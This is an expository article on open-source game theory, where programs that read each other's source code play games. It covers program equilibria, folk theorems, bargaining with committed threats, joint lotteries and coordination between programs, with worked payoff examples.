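# Open-Source Game Theory for Bargaining, Coordination and Many-Player Games

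## Games played by programs that read each other

Open-source game theory is a branch of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In an open-source game, each player submits a computer program to choose an action instead of choosing one directly, and every program can read the others' source code before it chooses. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, had in mind software agents on the internet, such as the proxies that bid for users in eBay auctions. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, apply the same model to human institutions, since companies can read each other's bylaws and bylaws work much like a program. Price-matching clauses and legal contracts, both examples in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, are similar everyday arrangements. Each party to a contract,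 for instance, agrees to honour it on condition that the other does.

Researchers long wrote these programs by hand and studied them on paper. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write them instead. They first tested whether models could tell from the code of 239 programs which would keep cooperating for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right in 84 to 88% of cases, depending on how thoroughly the experimenters had scrambled the names in the code.

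### The program game

Every open-source game is built on a base game, an ordinary game that supplies the actions and payoffs. The base game has n players. Each player i has a finite set of actions and a payoff function uᵢ, which assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions.

In the program game, each player submits a program at the same time. Player i's program, pᵢ, takes the source code of the other n − 1 programs as input and returns either an action aᵢ or a lottery over actions, from which the computer draws aᵢ. The actions take effect together, and player i receives uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ).

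The players are the people or firms who choose the programs. They submit their programs without seeing each other's code, and the programs then read it. A program often needs its own source code as well, either to compare it with another text or to work out how another program will react to it. Most authors give the program this code. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), the results do not depend on this, because a programmer can write a program that reproduces its own text (a "quine").

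A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which players choose programs instead of actions, so no single player can gain by submitting a different program. Formally, let Uᵢ be player i's payoff after all the programs have run. Then (p₁, …, pₙ) is a program equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative program p′ᵢ, replacing pᵢ with p′ᵢ while the other programs stay the same does not raise Uᵢ.

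The definition only makes sense if every program finishes. Suppose player 1 submits "run program 2 on my code and copy its action", and player 2 submits the same program with the roles swapped. Each program keeps starting the other and neither ever outputs an action, so the base game has no combination of actions to assign payoffs to.

Researchers have handled this in several ways:

- Tennenholtz allows only programs without loops, which always finish, and gives a very bad payoff to any player whose program is faulty.
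- Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, admit a set of programs only if each member halts on every member of the set, itself included.
- *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* offers the option of treating a program that never halts as if it had returned a default action, such as defection.
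- Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, leave the payoffs undefined and compare a player's program only with alternatives that do halt against the others. They also have to exclude programs that fail to halt on purpose. Otherwise a player could dodge a punishment by stalling the program that was about to inflict it.

### Cooperation between identical programs

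The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of two people who end up worse off because each does what is individually best. With the payoffs that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner use, and player 1's payoff first in each cell, it looks like this:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So in the base game both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if they had cooperated.

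If both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to mine, otherwise defect", the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If player 2 submits any other text, the comparison fails and player 1's program defects. Player 2 then gets 1 if its program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both less than 3. By symmetry, the same holds for player 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, even though the players play the game only once.

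McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) recounts this history and calls the program CliqueBot. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept, although McAfee's version came four years earlier. Tennenholtz later developed the idea into a general theory.

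Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If player 1 submits "always defect", player 2 can do no better than to defect too. More generally, Duclaux and colleagues prove that for any equilibrium of the base game in which nobody randomises, the players are in a program equilibrium if each submits a program that plays their equilibrium action no matter what it reads. Readable code thus adds equilibria to a game without removing these old ones, which matters a good deal when there are several equilibria to choose from.

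### Which outcomes the folk theorem allows

How far does this reach beyond the prisoner's dilemma? The general answer needs some vocabulary, and the table above is enough to explain it.

A payoff profile lists one payoff for each player. It is *feasible* if some combination of strategies produces it, where a strategy can be a single action or a lottery over actions. All four cells of the table are feasible. The profile (1.5, 4) is also feasible, because it is the average result when player 1 cooperates and player 2 tosses a fair coin to choose between cooperating and defecting. The profile (4, 4) is not feasible, because no combination of strategies gives both players that much. These examples assume that each player randomizes independently. Shared randomness, a random source that all programs can read, would make more profiles feasible in some games.

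A player's *minimax payoff* is the lowest payoff the other players can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible. In the table it is 1. If player 2 cooperates with probability q, player 1 can defect and get 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. This payoff is lowest when q = 0, where player 1 gets 1.

An outcome is *individually rational* if it gives every player at least the minimax payoff. Mutual cooperation, mutual defection and the lopsided (1.5, 4) are all individually rational. The cells (5, 0) and (0, 5) are not, because the player who gets 0 could secure 1 by defecting.

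An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no feasible alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is the only inefficient cell in the table. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only cell that is both efficient and individually rational.

According to the program folk theorem, which Tennenholtz proved for any number of players, a payoff profile is the result of some program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. The name comes from similar theorems about repeated games, in which players deter each other from deviating by threatening to punish in later rounds. A program game has no later rounds, so the programs themselves must contain the threat. Tennenholtz's programs resemble a larger CliqueBot. Each contains the agreed strategy for every player and the strategy to use against any player who submits a different text.

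Efficiency does not appear among the theorem's conditions. Mutual defection qualifies just as mutual cooperation does.

With more than two players, a player's minimax payoff depends on what the others can do to that player together. In a three-player example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 each choose between giving 3 to everybody, including themselves, and taking 8 for themselves alone. Player 1 can do nothing, move 3 from player 2 to player 3, or move 3 from player 3 to player 2. None of these choices affects player 1's own payoff. In the base game, players 2 and 3 both take the 8, so the payoffs are (0, 8, 8) if player 1 does nothing.

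To minimize player 2's payoff, player 3 takes the 8 and player 1 moves 3 away from player 2. Player 2's best reply is to take 8 as well, which leaves player 2 with 5 after the transfer. Player 3's minimax payoff is also 5, and player 1's is 0. If players 2 and 3 both give and player 1 makes no transfer, everyone gets 6. This exceeds all three minimax payoffs, so by the theorem (6, 6, 6) is reachable in a program equilibrium. The old outcome, (0, 8, 8), is reachable too. Both outcomes are efficient, so efficiency is not enough to choose between them, and player 1 prefers (6, 6, 6) while the other two prefer (0, 8, 8).

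### Three ways to examine a program

The equilibria in Tennenholtz's proof depend on comparing text. The method is simple and always finishes, but a single extra space in one copy makes two CliqueBots defect against each other. A player could add a list of other acceptable texts, but someone would have to write it in advance.

A program can instead search for a mathematical proof about what the other program will do. FairBot, from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Critch and colleagues study versions with a limit on proof length, including DUPOC, which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Proof search can recognise a cooperative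 program however it is written, but it can take enormous computation and may fail on a program as hard to interpret as a large neural network.

The remaining method is to run the other program. This works even on code that nobody can interpret, but two programs that simply run each other will never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates with some small probability and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its move. If that probability is 5% and two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

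All three methods can secure mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but they differ in which partners they can recognise and in their drawbacks. None of them specifies which outcome the programs should aim for, though there is little need for that in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Games in which the players want different things

Other base games are less straightforward. The table gives a small version of each of five games that recur in this field. The last column lists only outcomes that the players can reach without lotteries.

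| Base game | Rules and payoffs | Minimax payoff | Efficient and individually rational outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a sum | Two players each demand a whole number of units out of 10. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount demanded; otherwise both get 0. | 0 | All eleven exact divisions, from (10, 0) to (0, 10) |
| Battle of the sexes | Two people want to meet but prefer different places. Meeting at place A pays (2, 1), meeting at place B pays (1, 2), and missing each other pays (0, 0). | 2/3 | (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
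| Chicken | Two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, both get 0. | 1 | (3, 3), (4, 1) and (1, 4) |
| Stag hunt | Two hunters get 4 each if both go after a stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 in any case, and one who goes after the stag alone gets 0. | 3 | (4, 4) |
| Public good | Four players each keep or contribute 10 units. Contributions double in value, and all four players share the result equally. | 10 | 20 for everyone; or 25 for one player who keeps the 10 units and 15 for each of the other three |

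The 2/3 in the battle of the sexes comes from the other person choosing at random. They can hurt you most by going to your favourite place with probability 1/3, which leaves you with an average payoff of 2/3 wherever you go.

The stag hunt is the only one of the five games in which the players agree on the best outcome. Both hunters prefer to hunt the stag together, and the only obstacle is the risk of hunting it alone. Programs that can check each other before committing are well suited to removing that risk. In the other four games, the players' interests conflict. Each driver in Chicken would like the other to swerve. In the public goods game, each player would most like to be the only one who keeps the money, which yields 25 instead of the 20 each player gets when everyone pays. The three who pay still get more than the 10 they could each secure alone, so the folk theorem allows this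 arrangement whichever player is exempt.

The difficulty is clearest when two players divide a sum of 10. Both could submit the text "if the programs match, player 1 demands 7 and player 2 demands 3; otherwise demand 10". This is a program equilibrium, since anyone who submits a different text faces a demand for the whole sum and gets nothing. The same text with the 7 and the 3 swapped is also an equilibrium, and player 2 prefers it. If each player submits the version that favours them, the texts differ, so both programs demand 10 and both players receive 0, the disagreement outcome.

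This is miscoordination, because each player has followed its part of a different efficient equilibrium. Neither choice is an error under the folk theorem, which allows all eleven exact divisions of the 10 units and gives players who must submit at the same time no reason to choose one over another.

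## Which divisions conditional programs can sustain

The programs that split 10 units into 7 and 3 threaten to demand the whole sum if the other player submits any other text. A threat that leaves the other player with nothing can sustain almost any agreement, including very unequal ones and ones that waste most of the money.

### Three agreements and the threats behind them

Players can sustain an even split if both submit the text "if the other program is identical to this one, demand 5; otherwise demand 10". Each then gets 5. As with the 7 and 3, a player who switches to any other text gets 0, because the other program then demands 10. If the new program demands 1 or more, the demands exceed 10, and if it demands 0, the other player takes everything.

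For a split of 1 and 9, the matching programs demand 1 for player 1 and 9 for player 2. Player 1 has reason to dislike this agreement, but would get 0 instead of 1 by submitting any other program text. Player 2 would lose 9 by deviating, so neither player has a profitable deviation.

The same construction works if both programs demand 1 when they match, which leaves 8 units unclaimed. In the base game this outcome is not an equilibrium, because a player who expects a demand of 1 does best to demand 9. In the program game, a player can demand 9 only by submitting a different text. The other program then demands 10, so the player gets 0 instead of 1.

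A fallback demand of 10 is often harsher than necessary. If player 1's program demands d whenever the other program's text differs from its own, player 2 can still get 10 − d by demanding that amount. An agreed payoff of y for player 2 can therefore be sustained only if d is at least 10 − y. The table gives the lowest fallback demands that meet this condition.

| Agreed payoffs | Player 1's fallback demand | Player 2's fallback demand | Most a deviator can get |
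|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 for player 1, 9 for player 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

In the top two rows, the fallback equals the player's usual demand, so a program that always demands that amount would do just as well. Both divisions are already equilibria of the base game, so only the wasteful agreement needs a real threat to sustain it.

In the division game, 66 pairs of whole-number payoffs add up to 10 or less. Conditional programs can sustain all of them, because each pair gives both players at least their minimax payoff of 0. Without conditional programs or lotteries, the equilibria produce only 12 of these pairs, which are the eleven that add up to exactly 10 and the pair where both players get 0 because each demands 10. The 54 pairs that conditional programs add all waste part of the 10. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, conditional programs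 add the outcome both players want.

### Why costly threats are credible

Suppose player 1's program demands 10 from strangers, and player 2 submits a program that always demands 4. Player 1 gets nothing but could have had 6. If player 1 were choosing in person after seeing the demand for 4, taking the 6 would be sensible. Player 2 would know this and ignore the threat.

Code removes that moment of choice, because player 1 submits the program before seeing player 2's and the computer runs it as written. If the threat works, player 2 submits the matching text and the threat is never carried out, so player 1 never suffers the loss it would cause. This depends on player 1 being unable to edit the program after reading player 2's. Otherwise, player 1 would take the 6.

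The idea is older than program games. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, trace it to the economist Thomas Schelling, who saw that a player can gain by committing in advance. Their example is a player who hands the decision to an agent with an instruction that nobody can reverse. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, applied such tactics to situations ranging from the threat of massive retaliation to taking the right of way from a taxi.

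### How low a threat can push a player

A player may agree to less than they would get in ordinary play, because the other programs can punish a refusal. The floor is the player's minimax payoff, which can be much lower than their payoff in the base game's equilibrium. In the three-player game from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 each get 8 in ordinary play, but the others can hold either of them to 5.

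A two-player example shows how bad this can get. Two neighbours each get 3 if both are quiet. Making noise lowers a neighbour's own payoff by 1 and the other's payoff by 3. Each neighbour does better by being quiet whatever the other does, so in the base game's only equilibrium both are quiet and get 3. But either neighbour can hold the other to at most 0 by making noise.

Now suppose both submit the program "if the texts match, neighbour 1 makes noise and neighbour 2 is quiet; otherwise make noise". Neighbour 1 gets 2 and neighbour 2 gets 0. If either submits a different text, the other's program makes noise and the deviator gets at most 0. Neither can gain by deviating, so the programs are in equilibrium, even though both neighbours are worse off than in ordinary play.

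### Nash's bargaining with chosen threats

In the folk theorem, threats only deter deviations. In Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), the threats that players could make also determine how they share the gains from an agreement.

The calculation is easiest when payoffs are transferable, meaning that one player can pay the other and each unit paid is worth the same to both. Let M be the largest total payoff the two can earn. Each player first commits to a threat, an action to take if they fail to agree. If both carry out their threats, player 1 gets a and player 2 gets b, which is the disagreement outcome. The players then choose payoffs u₁ and u₂ that add up to M and maximize the product (u₁ − a)(u₂ − b), a rule from Nash's earlier work on bargaining.

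The two factors in this product are the players' gains over disagreement, and they always add up to M − a − b. The product is therefore largest when the gains are equal. Each player gets the disagreement payoff plus half of the total gain:

- Player 1 gets a + (M − a − b)/2 = (M + a − b)/2.
- Player 2 gets b + (M − a − b)/2 = (M − a + b)/2.

Suppose A and B have 10 to divide and would get 4 each without an agreement. They split the total evenly, 5 and 5. Then A finds a threat that, if carried out, would reduce A's payoff by 1 and B's by 4. Disagreement would now leave A with 3 and B with 0, so A gets (10 + 3 − 0)/2 = 6.5 and B gets 3.5. A gains 1.5 at B's expense without ever carrying out the threat.

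Only the difference a − b affects the split. A threat that would lower the threatener's payoff by 4 and the other player's by 1 would shift the split by 1.5 in the other player's favor. Nash's threats differ in this respect from the punishments in the folk theorem, which can hurt the punisher by any amount without affecting anyone's equilibrium payoff.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, analyze two hot-dog vendors who each choose between the airport, with 80 customers, and the beach, with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

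| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1 at the airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Vendor 1 at the beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach and earn a total of $400. They could earn $680 if vendor 2 moved to the airport, but vendor 2 will want something in return.

The payment depends on the threats. Vendor 1 wants a − b to be large. Threatening to go to the beach makes it 520 or 200, depending on vendor 2's threat, while threatening to go to the airport makes it only 80 or 40. Vendor 2 wants a − b to be small, and the beach is its better threat too. Both therefore threaten the beach, so a = 300 and b = 100. Vendor 1 gets (680 + 300 − 100)/2 = $440 and vendor 2 gets $240. To reach this split, vendor 1 earns $600 at the beach and pays $160 to vendor 2, who earns $80 at the airport.

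By the program folk theorem, if the vendors' programs could also order payments, they could sustain any division of the $680 that gives vendor 1 at least $300 and vendor 2 at least $100. Vendor 1 could then get anything from $300 to $580, whereas Nash's solution gives it exactly $440.

Kalai and Kalai show that the main theories of bargaining and arbitration all give the same answer when side payments are possible. Without side payments, their answers differ. In the hot-dog game, for example, Nash's rule gives an average of $420 and $140, with the vendors tossing a coin to decide who gets the beach, while a rule that equalises the gains gives $360 and $160. Which rule is fair, and whether a bargaining solution should reward threats at all, is a separate dispute.

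Nash also had to assume that someone would hold the players to their threats. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, quotes Nash's remark that the theory needs "a sort of umpire" for this. In a program game, the computer that runs the code enforces the commitments. Even with enforceable threats, Nash's two-stage game could have more than one equilibrium, so Nash needed a further argument to single out one division. He suggested one but did not pursue it, and Abreu and Pearce (2015) later worked it out formally in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*.

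### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues study commitments in general, of which programs are one kind. In their model, each player chooses a *commitment device*, which determines the player's action based on the other player's device. The device could be a lawyer, a contract or a newspaper advertisement.

A device must respond to the other device, not to the action it produces, because two devices that respond to each other's actions can be incompatible. If two shops both advertise "we will undercut any competitor's price by $50", for example, no pair of prices fits both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. If each advertisement instead names a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might place, the two advertisements always determine both prices.

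In this model, commitment must also be *voluntary*. For every action in the base game, a player must have a neutral device that takes that action whatever the other player chooses. The choice of action must also be private. The other player's device can detect that the player has not committed, but its response cannot depend on which action the player picked.

Their example is a divorce in which each spouse can cooperate or be aggressive, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. With the payoffs used earlier, each spouse gets 3 if both hire flexible lawyers. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer gets 1, and one who goes without a lawyer gets 1 by being aggressive or 0 by cooperating. Both therefore do best to keep their flexible lawyers.

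According to the commitment folk theorem, every finite two-player game has a set of voluntary devices that can produce all its individually rational payoffs in equilibrium, including those that require the players to coordinate a lottery. One set of devices is enough for all these equilibria. In Tennenholtz's theorem each player randomises independently, and this can make a large difference, as in a game that Kalai and colleagues call fight-or-relinquish:

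| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player's minimax payoff is 2. In the best equal outcome, a fair lottery picks exactly one player to fight, and each gets 5 on average. Players who randomise separately will sometimes both fight or both give way. If each fights with probability p, each gets 2p² + 10p(1 − p) on average. The maximum is 3⅛, at p = 5/8. Kalai and colleagues report the same figures, 5 and 3⅛, for a variant with two styles of fighting.

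Their devices let the players run the lottery without an outside source of randomness. Each player submits the name of a lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both name the same lottery, the devices add the two numbers and subtract 1 if the sum is 1 or more. In the fair lottery, player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes if the result is below 0.5, and otherwise they swap roles. If player 1 submits 0.7 and player 2 submits 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3, so player 1 fights.

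If at least one player picks a number at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever number the other picks. A player who names a different lottery or stays out faces the fallback action, which in this game is to fight, and gets at most 2 instead of 5.

This would fail if a device could read the other player's number and choose its own in response, so the paper excludes such devices. For real contracts, it suggests hiding the choice with cryptography. Each player submits a large number that is the product of two or three primes, and the outcome depends on whether both players used the same number of primes. Nobody else can feasibly work out how many primes a player used until that player reveals them.

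The two models also differ in how they treat a player who stays out. In Tennenholtz's setting, a player can submit a program that ignores the other player, but the other program can still read it and respond to the exact action it will take. In the other model, a neutral device keeps that action private. This privacy offers little protection in the division of 10 units, because the same fallback demand for 10 leaves a player who stays out with nothing, whatever that player privately decides to demand.

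### Leverage from one game to another

Conditional code can also affect a game in which the programs cannot read each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each submit a program, and a fair coin flip then determines which of two games the programs play.

If the coin lands heads, they play a prisoner's dilemma without access to each other's code. Each program decides whether to pay $100 so that the other player receives $200. If both pay, each gains $100. If only Alice pays, she loses $100 and Bob gains $200.

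If the coin lands tails, the programs can read each other and play an ultimatum game over $1,000. One of them, again chosen by a coin toss, proposes a division, and the other accepts or rejects it. If the other rejects it, both players get nothing.

In the prisoner's dilemma alone, both programs would defect. But in the ultimatum game, Alice's program can check what Bob's program would have done if the coin had landed heads. She writes her program to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and to insist on $500 in the ultimatum game if Bob's program would have cooperated too. If Bob's would have defected, hers insists on $700. As proposer it then offers Bob $300, and as responder it rejects any offer that gives Alice less than $700. Bob's options look like this:

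| Bob's program | Prisoner's dilemma | Ultimatum game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates and accepts an equal split | $100 | $500 | $300 |
| Defects and settles for $300 | $200 | $300 | $250 |
| Defects and refuses to settle for $300 | $200 | $0 | $100 |

Bob does best by cooperating. If he submits the same program as Alice, she faces the same choice, and both cooperate even though neither program can read the other. If Bob defects and settles, the extra $200 that Alice demands exactly covers her loss from his defection, so her average stays at $300.

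The leverage works even though the programs play only one of the two games. If the coin lands heads and Bob's program defects, Alice has no chance to punish him afterwards. Bob has an incentive to cooperate because he must write his program before he knows how the coin will land. If he could rewrite it after seeing heads, he would defect.

The ultimatum game must also be likely enough for Alice to deter Bob from defecting. If the prisoner's dilemma comes up with probability p, defecting gains Bob 100p on average, and Alice can take at most 500(1 − p) from him in return. She can deter him only if p is at most 5/6, and she can recover her full loss only if p is at most 5/7.

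Bob could also make a threat, with a program that defects in the prisoner's dilemma and rejects anything less than $500 in the ultimatum game. Alice's program is a good reply to Bob's if he gives way, but the rules of the game don't determine which of them should.

### Existence and selection

Folk theorems prove that equilibria exist, but not that players will adopt the programs or devices involved or reach any agreement.

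Serrano describes a similar weakness in some research on bargaining procedures. A designer can always write the rule "if everyone agrees on the recommended outcome, carry it out; otherwise impose a bad one". This rule works for any recommendation, so its success is not evidence for any particular one. The matching programs for 5 and 5, 1 and 9, and 1 and 1 follow the same pattern.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their own model. They imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. Without talking first, the two are unlikely to pick the same contract. The researchers think a non-binding conversation beforehand would probably solve this. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), by two of the same researchers, argues that game theory should go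 further and recommend one equilibrium, and offers the equal-gains split from the hot-dog example as a natural candidate.

A recommendation helps only if both players follow it. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) show in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* that two players can both end up with nothing even when each submits the best program given what they expect of the other.

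## Choosing between equilibria when both sides can read the code

How easily two players can end up with nothing depends on how they rank the equilibria. In *pure coordination*, they have no preference, as when two people want to meet and either of two places will do. In a *stag hunt*, they agree on the best equilibrium, but aiming for it is risky. In the *battle of the sexes*, each prefers a different equilibrium. Readable code helps a great deal in pure coordination and the stag hunt, but much less in the battle of the sexes.

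In a pure coordination game, two people each get 1 if they meet at place A or place B, and 0 if they miss each other. If they pick a place at random, they meet half the time. If one submits the program "always go to A" and the other submits "go wherever the other program goes", they are sure to meet. If both programs try to follow each other, they need a tie-break, such as going to the place that comes first in the alphabet. Any tie-break works if both programs use it, and neither person has a reason to insist on a different one.

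### Removing the risk from the stag hunt

In the stag hunt, each hunter can catch a hare alone for a guaranteed payoff of 3, or hunt a stag, which takes both hunters and gives each a half worth 4. If the other hunter goes after the stag with probability p, hunting the stag has an average payoff of 4p, so without readable code, it is worth the risk only if p is at least 3/4.

*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) analyses large populations of agents who keep adapting to each other's play and occasionally make mistakes. Whether the population settles on the better equilibrium or the safer one depends on the agents' attitude to risk. If one equilibrium is both better and safer, the population settles there whatever their attitude.

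Readable code makes hunting the stag safe as well as profitable. A hunter can submit the program "hunt the stag if the other program does, otherwise hunt a hare". The table compares this program with two fixed programs.

| | Always stag | Always hare | Stag if the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Always hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Stag if the other does** | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

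The conditional program always gets at least 3, the most that "always hare" can get. But it is still an equilibrium for both hunters to submit "always hare" and get 3 each, just as it is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma for both players to submit programs that always defect.

This poor equilibrium is less secure than it was in the base game, where a hunter who switched to the stag alone would lose 3. A hunter loses nothing by switching to the conditional program, so one who sees even a small chance that the other will hunt the stag should switch.

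The guarantee of 3 depends on how the program checks its partner. Oesterheld's simulating program, adapted to this game, hunts the stag without running a simulation with a probability of, say, 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. Against "always hare" it averages 2.85, because 5% of the time it hunts the stag alone. A more cautious programmer might make it hunt the hare in those 5% of cases instead, but then two copies would always hunt hares, because each chain of simulations ends with a hare and every program in the chain copies it.

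### Equal payoffs in the battle of the sexes

*Playing cooperatively with possibly treacherous partner* (2013) argues that communication is enough to reach the efficient equilibrium in a stag hunt, but not to settle a battle of the sexes. Players who meet repeatedly can take turns. If they meet only once, the paper recommends a random device to choose whose favourite equilibrium they play.

Suppose that meeting at place A pays (3, 1), meeting at place B pays (1, 3), and missing each other pays (0, 0). Player 1 goes to A with probability p and player 2 goes there with probability q, each using a private source of randomness. Their average payoffs are:

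- Player 1 gets 3pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).
- Player 2 gets pq + 3(1 − p)(1 − q).

These are equal only if pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to p + q = 1. Each player then gets 4p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. The best equal payoff with independent randomising is therefore 1 each, and the players miss each other half the time.

If both programs can read the same coin toss, they can go to A on heads and B on tails. They always meet, and each averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2. They cannot both average more than 2, since their payoffs never add up to more than 4.

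Nobody has to enforce the result of the toss in this game. If the coin shows heads, player 2 would rather both went to B, but would get 0 instead of 1 by going there alone. The programs therefore need to read the coin but not each other's code.

Other games give the loser of a lottery a reason to disobey it. In fight-or-relinquish, the loser is supposed to relinquish and get 0, but could get 2 by fighting. The programs therefore have to check each other's code as well as the result of the coin flip.

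Cooper and colleagues show how simulating programs can do this with an endless shared list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below a small threshold, such as 0.05. If the count is zero, the program acts at once. Otherwise it first runs every program, including itself, on versions of the list with some of the earliest numbers removed. The count is lower in each simulation, so the process eventually ends. Because the programs share the list, each can determine which action the lottery assigned to the other in every simulated round and check whether the other took it.

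Suppose each program in fight-or-relinquish obeys a fair lottery, but fights if the other disobeyed it in an earlier simulated round. Two such programs each get an average payoff of 5. With a threshold of 0.05, a program that always fights averages about 2.4 against one of them, because the other program detects its disobedience in roughly nine cases out of ten.

With a shared list, Cooper and colleagues' programs can sustain any feasible payoff profile that gives every player more than the minimax payoff, including profiles that need a joint lottery. The researchers prove that without a shared list, simulating programs cannot even reach all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's text-matching programs can.

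### Rules for breaking the tie

Players without a shared coin need another way to decide whose favourite place to meet at. The simplest is to assign roles, for example by always meeting at player 1's favourite. Each program must then know which player it is acting for. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, which extends proof-searching programs to other games, already requires this because different players may have different actions available.

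Without roles or randomness, two identical programs that choose between "insist on my place" and "give way" will always make the same choice and go to different places. Roles solve that problem but favour the same player every time, so player 2 has little reason to propose a rule that always gives player 1 the payoff of 3.

The programs could let their own source text decide instead. Suppose they are identical except for a three-letter name that each player chooses, and the player whose name comes first alphabetically gets their favourite place. Either player can then improve their position by choosing "aaa". If both do, the programs need a further rule to break the tie, and if that rule sends each to its own player's favourite place, both get 0. The players have much the same conflict over the name as they had over the place, since each wants to be the only one who writes "aaa".

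In a repeated game, the programs can favour the earlier name in even rounds and the later one in odd rounds, so players have little to gain from manipulating their names. Alternating doesn't help players who meet only once.

### A coin made from both programs

Two players can also use their programs to toss a coin jointly. Each privately tosses a coin and writes the result, 0 or 1, into their program. The programs are otherwise identical: "if the other program is the same as this one apart from the digit, go to A if the digits match and to B if they differ; otherwise go to my player's favourite place". A player who submits any other text gets at most 1, because the other program then goes to its own player's favourite place.

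If one player tosses honestly, the result is fair whatever the other writes, as in the joint lottery for fight-or-relinquish. Kalai and colleagues also describe a simpler contract of this kind for an indivisible item, such as custody of a child. Each side puts a 1 or a 2 in a sealed envelope.

The seal is essential because a player who learns the other's digit before submitting can get 3 every time. Player 1 would write the same digit, and player 2 would write the opposite one. Partial information also helps. If player 1 knows that player 2 writes 1 with probability 0.6, player 1 can write 1 and average 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, which leaves player 2 with 1.8.

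In a program game, the players submit their programs at the same time, so both digits are fixed before the programs read each other. Each digit must also be written in the program's text. A program that calculated its digit after reading the other program's digit would have the same advantage as a player who saw the other's choice first, but it would fail the text comparison.

If one side has to submit first, both can commit to their digits cryptographically and reveal them later. But the side that reveals last learns the result first, and may refuse to reveal its digits if it has lost. The rules therefore have to count a refusal as a loss.

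Even a fair coin flip can be written in many ways. One program text might assign matching digits to A and another might assign them to B, and programs with different versions would not recognize each other. A commenter in *Kidnapping and the game of chicken*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, raised this objection to a similar scheme but noted that the remaining problem is easier than the original game. Every fair version pays both players 2 on average, so they have no reason to argue over which to use, and one player can settle the choice with a single message to the other.

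### When each side expects the other to yield

Players who know about the coin may still not use it, because each may expect to do better by making a demand. DiGiovanni and colleagues show how this can go wrong in their Scheduling Game. Two people each have an AI assistant that negotiates a meeting time, and they meet only if both assistants choose the same slot.

| | Player 2: slot 1 | Player 2: slot 2 | Player 2: slot 3 |
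|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

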